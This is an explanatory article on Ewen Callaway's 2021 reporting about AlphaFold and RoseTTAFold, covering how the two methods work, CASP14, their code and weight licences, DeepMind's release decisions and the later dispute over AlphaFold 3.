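# Ewen Callaway's 2021 Reporting on AlphaFold, RoseTTAFold and the AlphaFold Database

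## What Callaway was reporting on in July 2021

AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold are computer programs that predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its chemical building blocks. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, built AlphaFold. In this report, "AlphaFold" refers to the second version, from 2020, unless otherwise specified. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington in Seattle built RoseTTAFold. On 15 July 2021, both groups published their methods and code. On 22 July, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) opened the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, a free online collection of predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins.

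Ewen Callaway covered these releases for Nature, the journal that also published DeepMind's papers. Scientific American, which carries some of his articles, describes him as a senior reporter at Nature, where his stories range from ancient DNA to drug discovery. His 15 July story covered AlphaFold's paper and code, as well as RoseTTAFold, and his 22 July story covered the database. The account below is based on the scientific papers, the organisations' announcements and other outlets' reporting. Callaway's two stories were not consulted.

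Few other writers mention Callaway's two July stories. Dudit, a user of the protein-folding game Foldit, linked to Nature's story on the database as an example of the news in *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*. Callaway's earlier piece on AlphaFold, from 30 November 2020, is easier to trace. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) cite it in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* as an example of the coverage they had contributed to. They had helped to judge the contest that made AlphaFold famous, so at least one of Callaway's stories drew on people who had seen the evidence first-hand. These mentions don't show how much influence the reporting had.

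### Protein structures and how scientists find them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. The protein's gene sets their order. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines which molecules the protein can bind, cut, carry or block. Kahn (2021) explained in *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge*, published in Fortune on the day the code came out, that most drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein's surface. The structural biologists Perrakis and Sixma (2021) add in *AI revolutions in biology* that drug developers use protein structures at every step, from the first search for small chemical fragments that stick to the target to the tuning of the final compound.

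The classic way to find a structure is X-ray crystallography. Researchers make the protein, purify it, crystallise it, fire X-rays at a crystal and work back from the pattern of scattered rays to the positions of the atoms. Any of these steps can fail. Proteins that sit in cell membranes, for instance, are very hard to crystallise. Even a good crystal may not be enough, because a detector records how strong each scattered beam is but not its phase (where the wave stands in its cycle), and the calculation needs both. The two main alternatives are cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers flash-freeze the protein and image it with electrons, and nuclear magnetic resonance, in which they infer which atoms lie close together from how the atoms respond to magnetic fields. All three methods take trial and error on expensive machines, so a single structure can take years of work, as DeepMind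 noted in *AlphaFold* (2020), the announcement of its result.

Reading a protein's sequence is much cheaper than determining its structure. By late 2020 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, held about 170,000 entries, while UniProt, the main sequence database, held about 180 million sequences. Even if every archived structure were of a different protein, fewer than one in a thousand sequences would have a structure.

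It was therefore appealing to predict protein structures without experiments. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that a protein's sequence should by itself determine its structure. If so, a computer should be able to predict the structure from the sequence. It can't try every shape, because a typical protein has around 10^300 possible conformations, by Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 estimate. The approach that eventually worked used a clue from evolution. If two residues with opposite charges touch in the folded protein and a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may no longer hold together unless the other charge reverses too. When biologists line up the same protein's sequences from many species, in what they call a multiple sequence alignment, such pairs show up as positions that tend to change together, even when they are far apart along the chain.

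The idea is old, and for a long time it worked badly. As Lupas and colleagues recount, early methods looked at one pair of positions at a time and could not distinguish residues that touch from residues whose changes are correlated for some other reason. From about 2010, researchers addressed this problem by analysing all the pairs at once. In 2017, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, improved the results again and could turn a list of likely contacts into estimates of distance.

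### CASP and the result of November 2020

In the early 1990s, reported successes in predicting protein structures were hard to trust, because some may have concerned proteins whose structures the predictors already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up a blind test called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since. The organisers send teams only the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Teams usually have three weeks to send back their models, and assessors compare these with the experimental structures without knowing which team submitted which model. Predictions did poorly in the early rounds, and the New York Times headlined its report on the second one "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

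CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessor lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and checks, for each residue, how far its central carbon atom sits from where it should be. With distances in ångströms (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom), the score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. Take a chain of 100 residues with 75 of them within 1 ångström, 92 within 2, 98 within 4 and all 100 within 8. It scores 91.25. Very roughly, 20 is what a random model gets, 50 means that the overall fold is right, and by about 90 the remaining differences are no bigger than the errors and artefacts to expect in the experiments themselves.

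At CASP14, in 2020, assessors scored 97 research groups on 96 proteins or parts of proteins. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports that predictions for about two-thirds of the targets matched experimental accuracy, and that another group beat AlphaFold on only four. The hardest targets, on which nearly every group used to fail, are those with no detectable relative of known structure. AlphaFold's median score on these was 87.0. Two years earlier, the best models for difficult targets had scored a little over 60, which was considered a major advance at the time.

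Scores this high made people suspicious. When organisers and assessors met online in August 2020, before they knew who was behind group 427, the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory was able to test the models on a receptor from the membrane of an archaeon, a single-celled organism. It had held X-ray data on the receptor for almost a decade but had failed to solve the structure because it lacked the phases. Researchers can get approximate phases from a model that already resembles the protein, but the model has to be very good. With AlphaFold's models, the laboratory solved the structure readily. Other groups' models had the right overall fold but too many local errors to work well. This test is stronger evidence than another high score because nobody, including Lupas, had a finished structure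 that could have leaked.

In *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research*, their press release of 30 November 2020, CASP's organisers called the problem largely solved for single proteins. Most proteins, however, work with others. One of AlphaFold's poorest results was for a piece of the bacterial flagellum, a 52-part assembly in which neighbouring copies shape each other, though CASP had not told the entrants about the neighbours. A program can also predict a chain's final shape without working out how the chain gets there. Baker told Chemistry World in 2021 that AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold were "essentially doing pattern recognition" and did not describe the folding process. Lupas and colleagues regard the complaint that a solution ought to bring understanding as a matter of semantics, but they too list the folding path, the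 protein's movements and its binding partners as work still to be done. The two sides differ mostly over what "protein folding problem" should mean. A biologist who only wanted the shape of one protein had less reason to care about that definition than about whether anyone outside DeepMind could use the program.

### Seven and a half months without the method

DeepMind's announcement of AlphaFold's results described the system in a few paragraphs and a flowchart. The company said it was preparing a journal paper "in due course" and exploring how to provide wider access, but it did not promise to release the code. Researchers who thought AlphaFold might help them could email a few lines about their work, though DeepMind warned that the team would not be able to answer everyone. It was also looking into specific diseases with a small number of specialist groups. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold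 team, gave a talk at the CASP14 conference on 1 December 2020. After that, outsiders knew in outline that AlphaFold was a neural network, trained as a single system from sequence to finished structure, that passes information back and forth between an alignment and a table of residue pairs.

The fullest account from the time of how useful the outline of AlphaFold 2 was to outsiders is *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a blog post by a doctoral student in Oxford's protein informatics group. It appeared in July 2021, after what it calls "eight long months of waiting". Georgy Derevyanko, who led an attempt to rebuild the system under the name OpenFold 2, had worked out its main elements soon after CASP14, and the blogger was disappointed to find no hidden insight about proteins in the published paper. But the system's performance seemed to depend on many engineering choices that a flowchart could not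 convey. Most groups had also been experimenting with a complicated type of network for handling three-dimensional shapes, while DeepMind turned out to have used a much simpler one. Baker's group, which set out to build its own tool, had about five hints to go on.

Even Lupas and colleagues, who had judged the contest, could describe the method in May 2021 only from Jumper's talk and the opinions of other experts. They put off a closer evaluation until DeepMind published.

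Several CASP14 teams ran public servers, where anyone could paste in a sequence and get a model back. By the organisers' figures, the servers at CASP14 did about as well as the best entrants of 2018. Only AlphaFold consistently came close to experimental results, and DeepMind had not entered it as a server. So in the spring of 2021, a biologist with a new sequence could get a prediction only about as good as the best of 2018. Researchers also could not test AlphaFold on proteins outside CASP's selection, such as antibodies or artificial proteins, for which the evolutionary record may offer little help.

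The first AlphaFold set a precedent that was not entirely reassuring. DeepMind won CASP13 with it in December 2018 but did not publish the method until January 2020, about thirteen months later, and the accompanying code worked only on the CASP13 proteins. The wait for the second AlphaFold's method was shorter, and part of it was the normal journal process, since DeepMind submitted its manuscript on 11 May 2021. That manuscript already promised open code, according to a correction in *AlphaFold 2 is here* that credits "a reputable source". Outsiders could not have known this in the winter, when they had only the company's statement that it was exploring the options.

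On 15 July 2021, Nature published Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The companion paper, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, followed a week later. A proteome is the full set of proteins that an organism's genes encode. In *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world’s hands*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2021), presented the releases as fulfilling a pledge made at CASP to share the methods and give broad access. That pledge, as he described it, is firmer than the commitment in the company's written announcement of November 2020.

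| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | CASP14's organisers and assessors discuss the startling entries of group 427, later revealed as AlphaFold |
| 30 November 2020 | CASP and DeepMind announce the result; Callaway reports it in Nature |
| 1 December 2020 | Jumper outlines the method at the CASP14 conference |
| 11 May 2021 | DeepMind submits its methods paper |
| 24 May 2021 | Lupas and colleagues publish their review, with the method still known only in outline |
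| 15 July 2021 | Jumper and colleagues publish the method, and DeepMind releases the code; Baker's group publishes RoseTTAFold and its code; Callaway's first July story appears |
| 22 July 2021 | Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues publish the human predictions; DeepMind and EMBL open the database; Callaway's second July story appears |

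## What DeepMind published, and how it decided to release it

The paper published on 15 July 2021 gave the details that Jumper's talk had left out. Its supplement describes the system in 32 pseudocode algorithms, so outsiders could now follow a prediction from start to finish.

### From a sequence to a structure

A user gives AlphaFold a protein's sequence. Standard tools then search several databases for related sequences and align them. One database holds about 2.2 billion sequences, including many from organisms in soil and seawater. If the Protein Data Bank has structures of related proteins, AlphaFold can also use a few as templates.

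The network keeps its working information in two tables. The alignment table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has a cell for every pair of residues, so a chain of 300 residues needs 90,000 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers rather than a distance. Training adjusts the network until those numbers carry information about the two residues' relative positions.

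Jumper and colleagues call the first stage of the network the Evoformer. It consists of 48 blocks, and each block updates both tables. To pass information from the alignment to the pair table, a block goes down two columns of the alignment at once, combines the two entries in each row and adds up the results. In simplified form, the update to the cell for residues i and j is

Σₛ aₛᵢ ⊗ bₛⱼ

where s runs over the sequences, a and b are lists of numbers that the network computes from the alignment's entries, and ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. If two positions tend to change together across species, the sum reflects it. Information also flows back: when a block compares positions within a sequence, the pair table affects how much each position contributes. An earlier system took the step from alignment to pairs only once. AlphaFold repeats it in every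 block, so a better guess about which residues touch can change what the network extracts from the alignment, and that can improve the guess again.

The entries in the pair table need to be consistent, because distances in space constrain one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 9 ångströms apart. A table filled in one pair at a time can easily break this rule. Each Evoformer block therefore uses "triangle updates", which update the cell for A and C using the cells for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. These updates come in two forms. Networks with only one form still produce accurate structures, but networks with both do better. Combining the relevant cells makes consistency easier to learn, though the Evoformer doesn't strictly enforce it.

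The second stage, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts and turns them into place over several rounds. It calculates each move relative to the residue's own position and orientation, so the result doesn't depend on how the whole protein is turned. The pieces can separate, although in a real protein each residue is bonded to the next. This lets the module correct one part of the chain without moving the rest. A penalty late in training discourages broken bonds, and a conventional physics program repairs any that remain in the final structure. The repair makes the structure more realistic chemically but no more accurate by the usual scores.

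During training, the network needs a measure of how wrong its structure is. DeepMind's measure lines up the predicted and true structures on one residue, records how far off every atom is, and repeats this for each of the other residues. Leaving out scaling, it is

error = average of min(dₖᵢ, c) over all residues k and atoms i

where dₖᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i when the structures are lined up on residue k, and c is a cap that stops a few wild errors from dominating. A protein and its mirror image have identical internal distances, so a measure based only on those could not tell them apart. This one can.

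AlphaFold feeds its output back in and runs the network again, which DeepMind calls recycling. To see how the predicted structure changes along the way, Jumper and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate structure module for each of its 48 blocks. Over four passes, this produced 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the right fold appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the structure changed several times and settled only near the end.

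DeepMind trained AlphaFold on experimental structures released by 30 April 2018 and on a large set of AlphaFold's own predictions. To make this set, it had a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 further sequences and kept the confident results. It then trained the same design again from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions. The second time, DeepMind cropped the proteins and thinned out their alignments, so the new network had to reach the same answers from less information, and its accuracy improved considerably. The team also removed components of the system one by one and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy.

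Finally, a small extra network produces the confidence score, pLDDT. For each residue, it estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the distances to nearby residues would match those in an experimental structure. DeepMind counts scores above 70 as confident and above 90 as very confident. On 10,795 chains, pLDDT was very close to the true score on average, with a pLDDT of 80 corresponding to a true score of about 79. But the correlation was 0.76, so the two scores could differ noticeably for individual chains.

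A high pLDDT also does not guarantee that a protein's domains, parts that fold more or less independently, are in the right place relative to each other. Many proteins have several domains, and AlphaFold can predict each one correctly but misplace them. To check their placement, *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) directs users to a second measure, the predicted aligned error, which estimates how far one residue would be from its true position if the predicted and real structures were lined up on another residue.

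### Accuracy, speed and limits

Jumper and colleagues calculated the error in AlphaFold's CASP14 predictions by aligning each prediction with the experimental structure, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of residues, and taking the root mean square of the distances between matching central carbon atoms. Across 87 protein domains, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. With all atoms included, the figures were 1.5 and 3.5.

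Dropping 5% of the residues makes any method look slightly more accurate. It keeps flaws in the experimental structures from affecting the score, but according to the paper, some of the dropped residues are real mistakes. A larger test, on 3,144 chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it, is more informative about everyday use. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. These were whole chains, so misplaced domains counted against AlphaFold. However, the test could include only proteins whose structures researchers had determined, and biologists often want predictions for the others.

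The released code is fast. On one V100, a graphics processor for data centres, a single model takes about 1.1 minutes for a protein of 384 residues and 2.1 hours for one of 2,500. At CASP14, DeepMind had used ensembling, which runs the main part of the network several times on different random selections from the alignment. This raises the time for the 384-residue protein to 9.2 minutes. DeepMind later found that ensembling made almost no difference to accuracy and switched it off for most purposes. A complete prediction takes longer, because the standard procedure searches the databases, runs five models and keeps the most confident result. The full databases filled 2.2 terabytes of disk, which was inconvenient for a small laboratory.

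Jumper and colleagues describe two main limits. The first is that AlphaFold needs related sequences to compare. Accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while more than about 100 bring only small gains. They hypothesize that the network needs the alignment to find the rough fold but can refine the details largely without it. They also reran the CASP14 proteins without two databases rich in environmental sequences. The average GDT fell by 6.1 points, but scores for most proteins barely changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

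AlphaFold is also much weaker on chains whose shape comes mainly from contact with different proteins, such as a piece that bridges two parts of a larger complex. But it is often accurate for complexes made of several copies of the same protein, even when the copies wrap around each other.

A subtler limitation comes from the training data. AlphaFold produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, regardless of the experimental conditions. This sometimes helps, as in one CASP14 protein where it arranged the side chains correctly around a zinc ion, although it does not represent zinc. But Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues still listed a protein's movements and the effects of single mutations among the problems to address.

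### What the licences allowed

DeepMind released the paper, the code and the weights together. The paper explains the method, and programmers can run or change the code, but it needs the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training, to predict anything. The blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here* confirmed that the code worked on any protein, unlike the code for the first AlphaFold.

DeepMind did not release its training code or prepared training data, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. Anyone who wanted to train their own weights had to recreate both. They also needed a lot of computing power. DeepMind's training run used 128 cores of Google's specialised chips for about 11 days.

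DeepMind released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and the weights under a Creative Commons licence that allowed only non-commercial use (CC BY-NC 4.0). Jumper and colleagues wrote that both were available "under an open-source license", but the usual definition of open source rules out restrictions on commercial use, so only the code met it.

DeepMind licensed its predictions more permissively than the weights that produced them. The database, which opened a week later, was free for commercial and academic use, provided that users gave credit. So in July 2021 a drug company could download DeepMind's predicted structure of a human protein and build a product on it, but could not use the weights to predict the structure of its own engineered variant.

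Google DeepMind's *Releases* records that version 2.1.2 of the software moved the weights to a licence that allows commercial use with credit (CC BY 4.0). The weights themselves did not change. Alvarez, in *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, copied the change into another repository, where the new wording appears alongside a weights file dated 19 January 2022. DeepMind therefore probably lifted the restriction around that date, about six months after the original release.

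### DeepMind's account of its decision

In September 2022, fourteen months after publishing the code, DeepMind explained how it had decided on the release in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). The company says it began to consider the consequences while preparing for CASP14. Many of the questions were beyond its expertise, so it consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. An internal review committee of researchers, ethicists, security specialists and others then endorsed the releases.

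By this account, DeepMind was initially cautious about accidental or deliberate harm. The consultations made it "clearer that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because many practical barriers remained. Future advances would need their own assessment. Many of the experts also argued that a tool relevant to so many areas of science would do the most good if it were free and widely available.

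DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to keep them and label them clearly. Experimental biologists stressed that they needed a reliable confidence score for each part of a structure. Others worried that AlphaFold would widen the gap between rich and poor fields, and urged DeepMind to directly help researchers working on neglected tropical diseases. DeepMind later worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

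This is DeepMind's own retrospective account of a decision that had turned out well for it, and outsiders can check little of the account. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not name the experts, describe any disagreement among them or spell out the practical barriers that the safety argument depends on. The argument is still plausible, because someone who knows a protein's shape is far from being able to produce the protein and use it to hurt people. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues add that DeepMind knew of no misuse by September 2022. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since anyone can download the program and DeepMind might never learn of its misuse.

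They also do not discuss money, although the non-commercial licence on the weights suggests that someone at DeepMind had considered it. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, from August 2026, mentions reports that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google, which gained prestige from it but little direct revenue.

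### AlphaFold 3 and the dispute over its code

Commercial interests were evident with the next version, AlphaFold 3, which Nature published in May 2024. It also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Predicting drug binding is valuable to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that DeepMind had launched to build on AlphaFold. This time DeepMind released no code or weights with the paper. Researchers got a website for non-commercial use, and GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports their complaint that it accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not test their own drug candidates.

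Callaway also covered this release. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president who co-wrote the 2022 account, told him that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, quotes the interview in his Undark opinion piece, *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*. He mainly objects to the conduct of Nature, whose own policy asks authors to make their code promptly available. Ten scientists made a similar complaint to the journal's editors in a letter that had gathered more than 1,000 signatures by 28 May. Nature replied that its editors may make exceptions, and that publishing research from private companies helps spread knowledge.

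Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, also appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason for publishing without code. Johnson is sceptical because DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason. He points out that when DeepMind had safety concerns in 2023 about AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, it published the code and held back parts of the model. It could have done the same with AlphaFold 3 if it had the same concern. On the public evidence, he seems to be right that the main reason was commercial, although DeepMind had consulted about 50 experts, partly on possible risks.

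Soon after the letter, Kohli promised a version for academic use within six months, and DeepMind roughly met that deadline. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the release to November 2024. According to Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, the code was at first under a non-commercial licence. Researchers had to ask Google for the weights. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* page listed the code under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but access to the weights was still at the company's "sole discretion".

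| Release | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, July 2021 | Any use | Free to download, non-commercial use only |
| AlphaFold, from about January 2022 | Any use | Any use, with credit |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Unpublished | Unpublished; website for non-commercial use |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Non-commercial use only | On request, for academic research |
| AlphaFold 3, mid-2026 | Any use | On request, under Google's own terms |

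The critics wanted to be able to check the system, and later work shows why that matters. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran the public code with the official weights nearly 21,000 times on six kinds of hardware. Moving the same job between two generations of Google's chips changed which structure AlphaFold 3 ranked first in 18% of 300 predictions. The practical effect was small, because the competing structures were usually almost identical. Still, users get no warning in the documentation or the program's output that the ranking can change, and nobody could have run this experiment through the website.

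### DeepMind's position in 2026

By July 2026, DeepMind, now called Google DeepMind, was talking about biological risk very differently. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), a joint statement with Isomorphic Labs, sets two goals, to prevent the misuse of its models and to help governments and scientists prepare for outbreaks. The company describes a process of threat modelling, evaluations, safeguards and monitoring for models such as Gemini, its general-purpose AI. It is also working on a watermark to help companies that make DNA to order spot risky AI-generated sequences. It now offers its latest systems to "trusted" researchers working on vaccines and other countermeasures, whereas the experts of 2020 and 2021 had argued for free and widespread access.

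This does not necessarily mean that DeepMind has changed its mind about AlphaFold. The 2022 account had already said that future advances would need separate assessment, and a general-purpose model that can help to plan experiments raises different questions from a program that predicts shapes. But restricted access also benefits a company that is developing drugs, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the caution is about safety. AlphaFold's database and prediction server were still open to the public in August 2026, and DeepMind cannot revoke the Creative Commons licence it chose for the 2021 weights.

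## How RoseTTAFold was built without AlphaFold's code

Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in David Baker's laboratory, felt both dread and excitement when DeepMind announced its CASP14 result. "It felt like I just lost my job," Baek recalled in the Endpoints News article *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*. Baek went on to lead the RoseTTAFold project. The team had no paper or code to work from, only what DeepMind had disclosed around the conference. Baek told Chemistry World that it was like copying a great painting from hearsay, without knowing the colours or the technique.

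Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five features of AlphaFold that they took from the conference:

1. AlphaFold starts from the multiple sequence alignment itself. Earlier systems first reduced the alignment to statistics about which positions change together.
2. It uses attention, which can relate any two positions however far apart they are. Earlier networks used convolution, which works through a table of residue pairs one small neighbourhood at a time.
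3. It has two tracks, one for the alignment and one for the pair table, and passes information back and forth between them.
4. It refines the atoms' coordinates directly, with an SE(3)-equivariant Transformer. If the input structure is turned or shifted, the output of such a network turns or shifts with it.
5. It learns end to end, so the error in the final coordinates adjusts every layer of the network, all the way back to the sequence.

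The fourth hint was slightly misleading, because DeepMind's network was much simpler than the existing type that RoseTTAFold uses. The wrong guess may not have mattered much. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's papers before publication, points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that AlphaFold performs almost as well without this component, as long as recycling stays on. The list also omits triangle updates and training with the network's own confident predictions.

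### From two tracks to three

Baker's group tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. Its first success was a two-track network like the one in DeepMind's outline. That network did considerably better than trRosetta, the group's previous system, which had placed second to AlphaFold at CASP14.

A two-track network works out the coordinates only after it has finished with the alignment and the distances. Baek and colleagues thought a rough three-dimensional structure might be useful earlier, so they added a third track that holds the coordinates of the protein's backbone. Suppose the alignment weakly suggests that residues 20 and 150 touch. Once the network has placed the whole chain in space, that contact may fit well with everything around it or prove impossible. This information can flow back to the pair table and the alignment track and affect what the network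 extracts next. According to Chemistry World, RoseTTAFold works on the first two tracks for a while before it brings in the third.

AlphaFold's structure module, by contrast, starts only after the Evoformer has finished. Recycling reduces this difference by returning the predicted structure to the start of AlphaFold's network, but only between complete passes.

The three-track network was more accurate than the two-track one. Both had the same training data and were otherwise similar, so the third track probably explains the difference. But a good predictor doesn't need a third track, since AlphaFold had none and was more accurate than the three-track network.

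The three-track network was too large to train on big proteins with the memory available, so Baker's group trained it on crops, each made of two separate stretches of a protein totaling 260 residues. To predict a whole protein's structure, RoseTTAFold processes many crops and averages the results. Cropping was meant to save memory, but it also proved more accurate than processing the whole protein at once. Baek and colleagues suspect that the most useful related sequences differ from one region of a protein to another, and that cropping helps to select them.

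RoseTTAFold can produce a structure in two ways. The end-to-end version produces the backbone's coordinates directly. The other passes the predicted distances and orientations to pyRosetta, an older modelling program, which builds a complete structure with side chains. The pyRosetta version was more accurate, probably because the end-to-end version ignores side chains and because memory limits had kept the group from training it fully.

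### Accuracy and speed

On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly outperformed the two best servers and the Baker group's own entry, but not AlphaFold. Baek and colleagues ran this comparison after the contest, so it was not a blind test. For a blind test they used CAMEO, which continuously evaluates prediction servers by sending them sequences as experimenters submit the matching structures to the Protein Data Bank. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, CAMEO released 69 targets of medium or high difficulty, and RoseTTAFold did better on them than all the other servers in the comparison, including SWISS-MODEL, IntFOLD and the group's own Robetta. AlphaFold was not among them, so CAMEO did not measure the gap between the two programs.

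Baek and colleagues offer three possible reasons for that gap. Their hardware limited the size of the networks they could explore. DeepMind might have had a better design or a better measure of error for training. It might also have used more computing power for each prediction, since it had reported using several graphics processors for days on a single protein, while RoseTTAFold makes one pass through its network.

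DeepMind's paper showed that the released AlphaFold network takes only minutes on a typical protein, not days as previously thought. It still makes four passes, and Jumper and colleagues found that this repetition markedly improves accuracy. Baker's group had tried something similar by feeding predicted structures back in as templates. Some of the resulting models were better, but the group could not reliably identify them from the program's confidence estimates.

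For a protein of fewer than 400 residues, the end-to-end version needs about 10 minutes on an RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card. The Institute for Protein Design, which Baker directs, advertised that a structure takes "as little as ten minutes on a single gaming computer". That figure is for the less accurate version and excludes about 1.5 hours of searching for related sequences and templates. The more accurate pyRosetta version takes 5 minutes on the graphics card and then an hour on 15 ordinary processor cores. Even with the search, a laboratory could have the more accurate model in under three hours on hardware it could afford.

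### Crystal structures and human proteins

Baek and colleagues tested whether the models were good enough to rescue stalled experiments, using four recent X-ray datasets that crystallographers had been unable to turn into structures. The proteins were a cattle enzyme, a bacterial enzyme, a protein from a bacterium's outer surface layer and a protein that a wood-rotting fungus secretes.

The phases were missing, as they had been for the receptor in Lupas's laboratory. In molecular replacement, a crystallographer takes a model that resembles the protein and searches for the position in the crystal where it would best reproduce the measured scattering. The crystallographer then calculates phases from the model and combines them with the measured strengths of the beams to make a first map of where the protein's electrons are. They correct the model to fit the map, calculate better phases and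 repeat the process. If the starting model is too inaccurate, the map can't be used to correct it.

The better model made a large difference for the surface-layer protein. Its only relative in the Protein Data Bank was distant and covered just 38% of the sequence, all in the first of the protein's two domains. When the group later compared this relative with the finished structure, 54 of its central carbon atoms aligned to within 3 ångströms of their counterparts, with a typical error of 1.69 ångströms. In RoseTTAFold's model of the same domain, 95 atoms aligned that closely, with a typical error of 0.98 ångströms. RoseTTAFold also supplied a model of the second domain, which had no known relative in the archive. The researchers gave more weight to the parts of the models with low estimated errors.

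All four datasets yielded structures with RoseTTAFold's models, and none did with trRosetta's. The improvement since CASP14 was therefore large enough to matter to experimenters. Four proteins are a small sample, and the group chose them, but at least one outside user soon had a similar experience. Casper Wilkins of the Technical University of Denmark said in a tweet quoted by GeekWire that RoseTTAFold had made it possible to solve the structure of an enzyme that had caused "a lot of headache".

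The group also modelled 693 domains from human proteins that had no close relatives with known structures, a week before DeepMind released predictions for nearly the whole human proteome. Just over a third of the models passed the group's threshold for a good prediction. On CASP14 proteins, models above that threshold had an average error of 2.6 ångströms, which is accurate enough to recognise a fold but often too coarse to show the details of a drug's binding site.

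A recognisable fold can still suggest what a protein does. People who lack a working copy of the protein TANGO2 develop metabolic disorders, but its function was unknown. RoseTTAFold's model of TANGO2 resembles a family of enzymes, and the residues that would form the active site are in the right places. Three known disease mutations lie near that site. Baek and colleagues propose that TANGO2 is an enzyme that cuts a carbon–nitrogen bond in some component of a membrane. This hypothesis still needs laboratory testing, but it is much more specific than what biologists had before.

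### Protein complexes

Cropping also had the side effect of letting RoseTTAFold model protein complexes. Because the network had learned from pairs of disconnected stretches of sequence, it could cope with breaks in a chain, and two separate proteins look much like one protein with a break in it. The group gave it the sequences of two or three proteins at once and got back a model of the complex, with each chain predicted in the presence of the others. The usual procedure was to model each protein alone and then dock the finished shapes as rigid bodies, which works poorly if the proteins change shape when they bind.

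Many RoseTTAFold models of protein complexes with known structures from the bacterium *E. coli* scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The network was trained only on single proteins, so it could not have memorised how the proteins in these complexes fit together. It needed evolutionary evidence, and its predictions improved with more pairs of related sequences to compare.

Baek and colleagues then modelled a four-chain human complex, the immune signal interleukin-12 bound to its receptor. An earlier cryo-electron microscopy map had shown the overall arrangement but was too blurred to show one important contact in detail. The model fits the map well and predicts which residues touch. The fit supports the overall arrangement, but the map cannot confirm the individual contacts, which were the new part of the prediction.

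In July 2021, RoseTTAFold seemed to be ahead of AlphaFold only in predicting protein complexes. DeepMind had built and tested AlphaFold mainly for single protein chains.

### The server and the licence

Biologists could use RoseTTAFold without installing it, by pasting a sequence into the group's public server, Robetta. They submitted more than 4,500 proteins in about a month. AlphaFold had no equivalent server on the day of its release. Kahn reported that DeepMind had talked about a possible interface for outside researchers but had not announced one. In *AlphaFold 2 is here*, Carlos Outeiral wrote that he could not get AlphaFold to run on an ordinary laptop, though it ran well on a computing server.

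Baker's group also put its code and weights on GitHub shortly before the paper came out. More than 140 research teams soon downloaded the program, according to the University of Washington's press release of 15 July. The release contrasts the group with DeepMind, which had not yet made its method available, but that contrast became outdated the same day, when DeepMind published its method.

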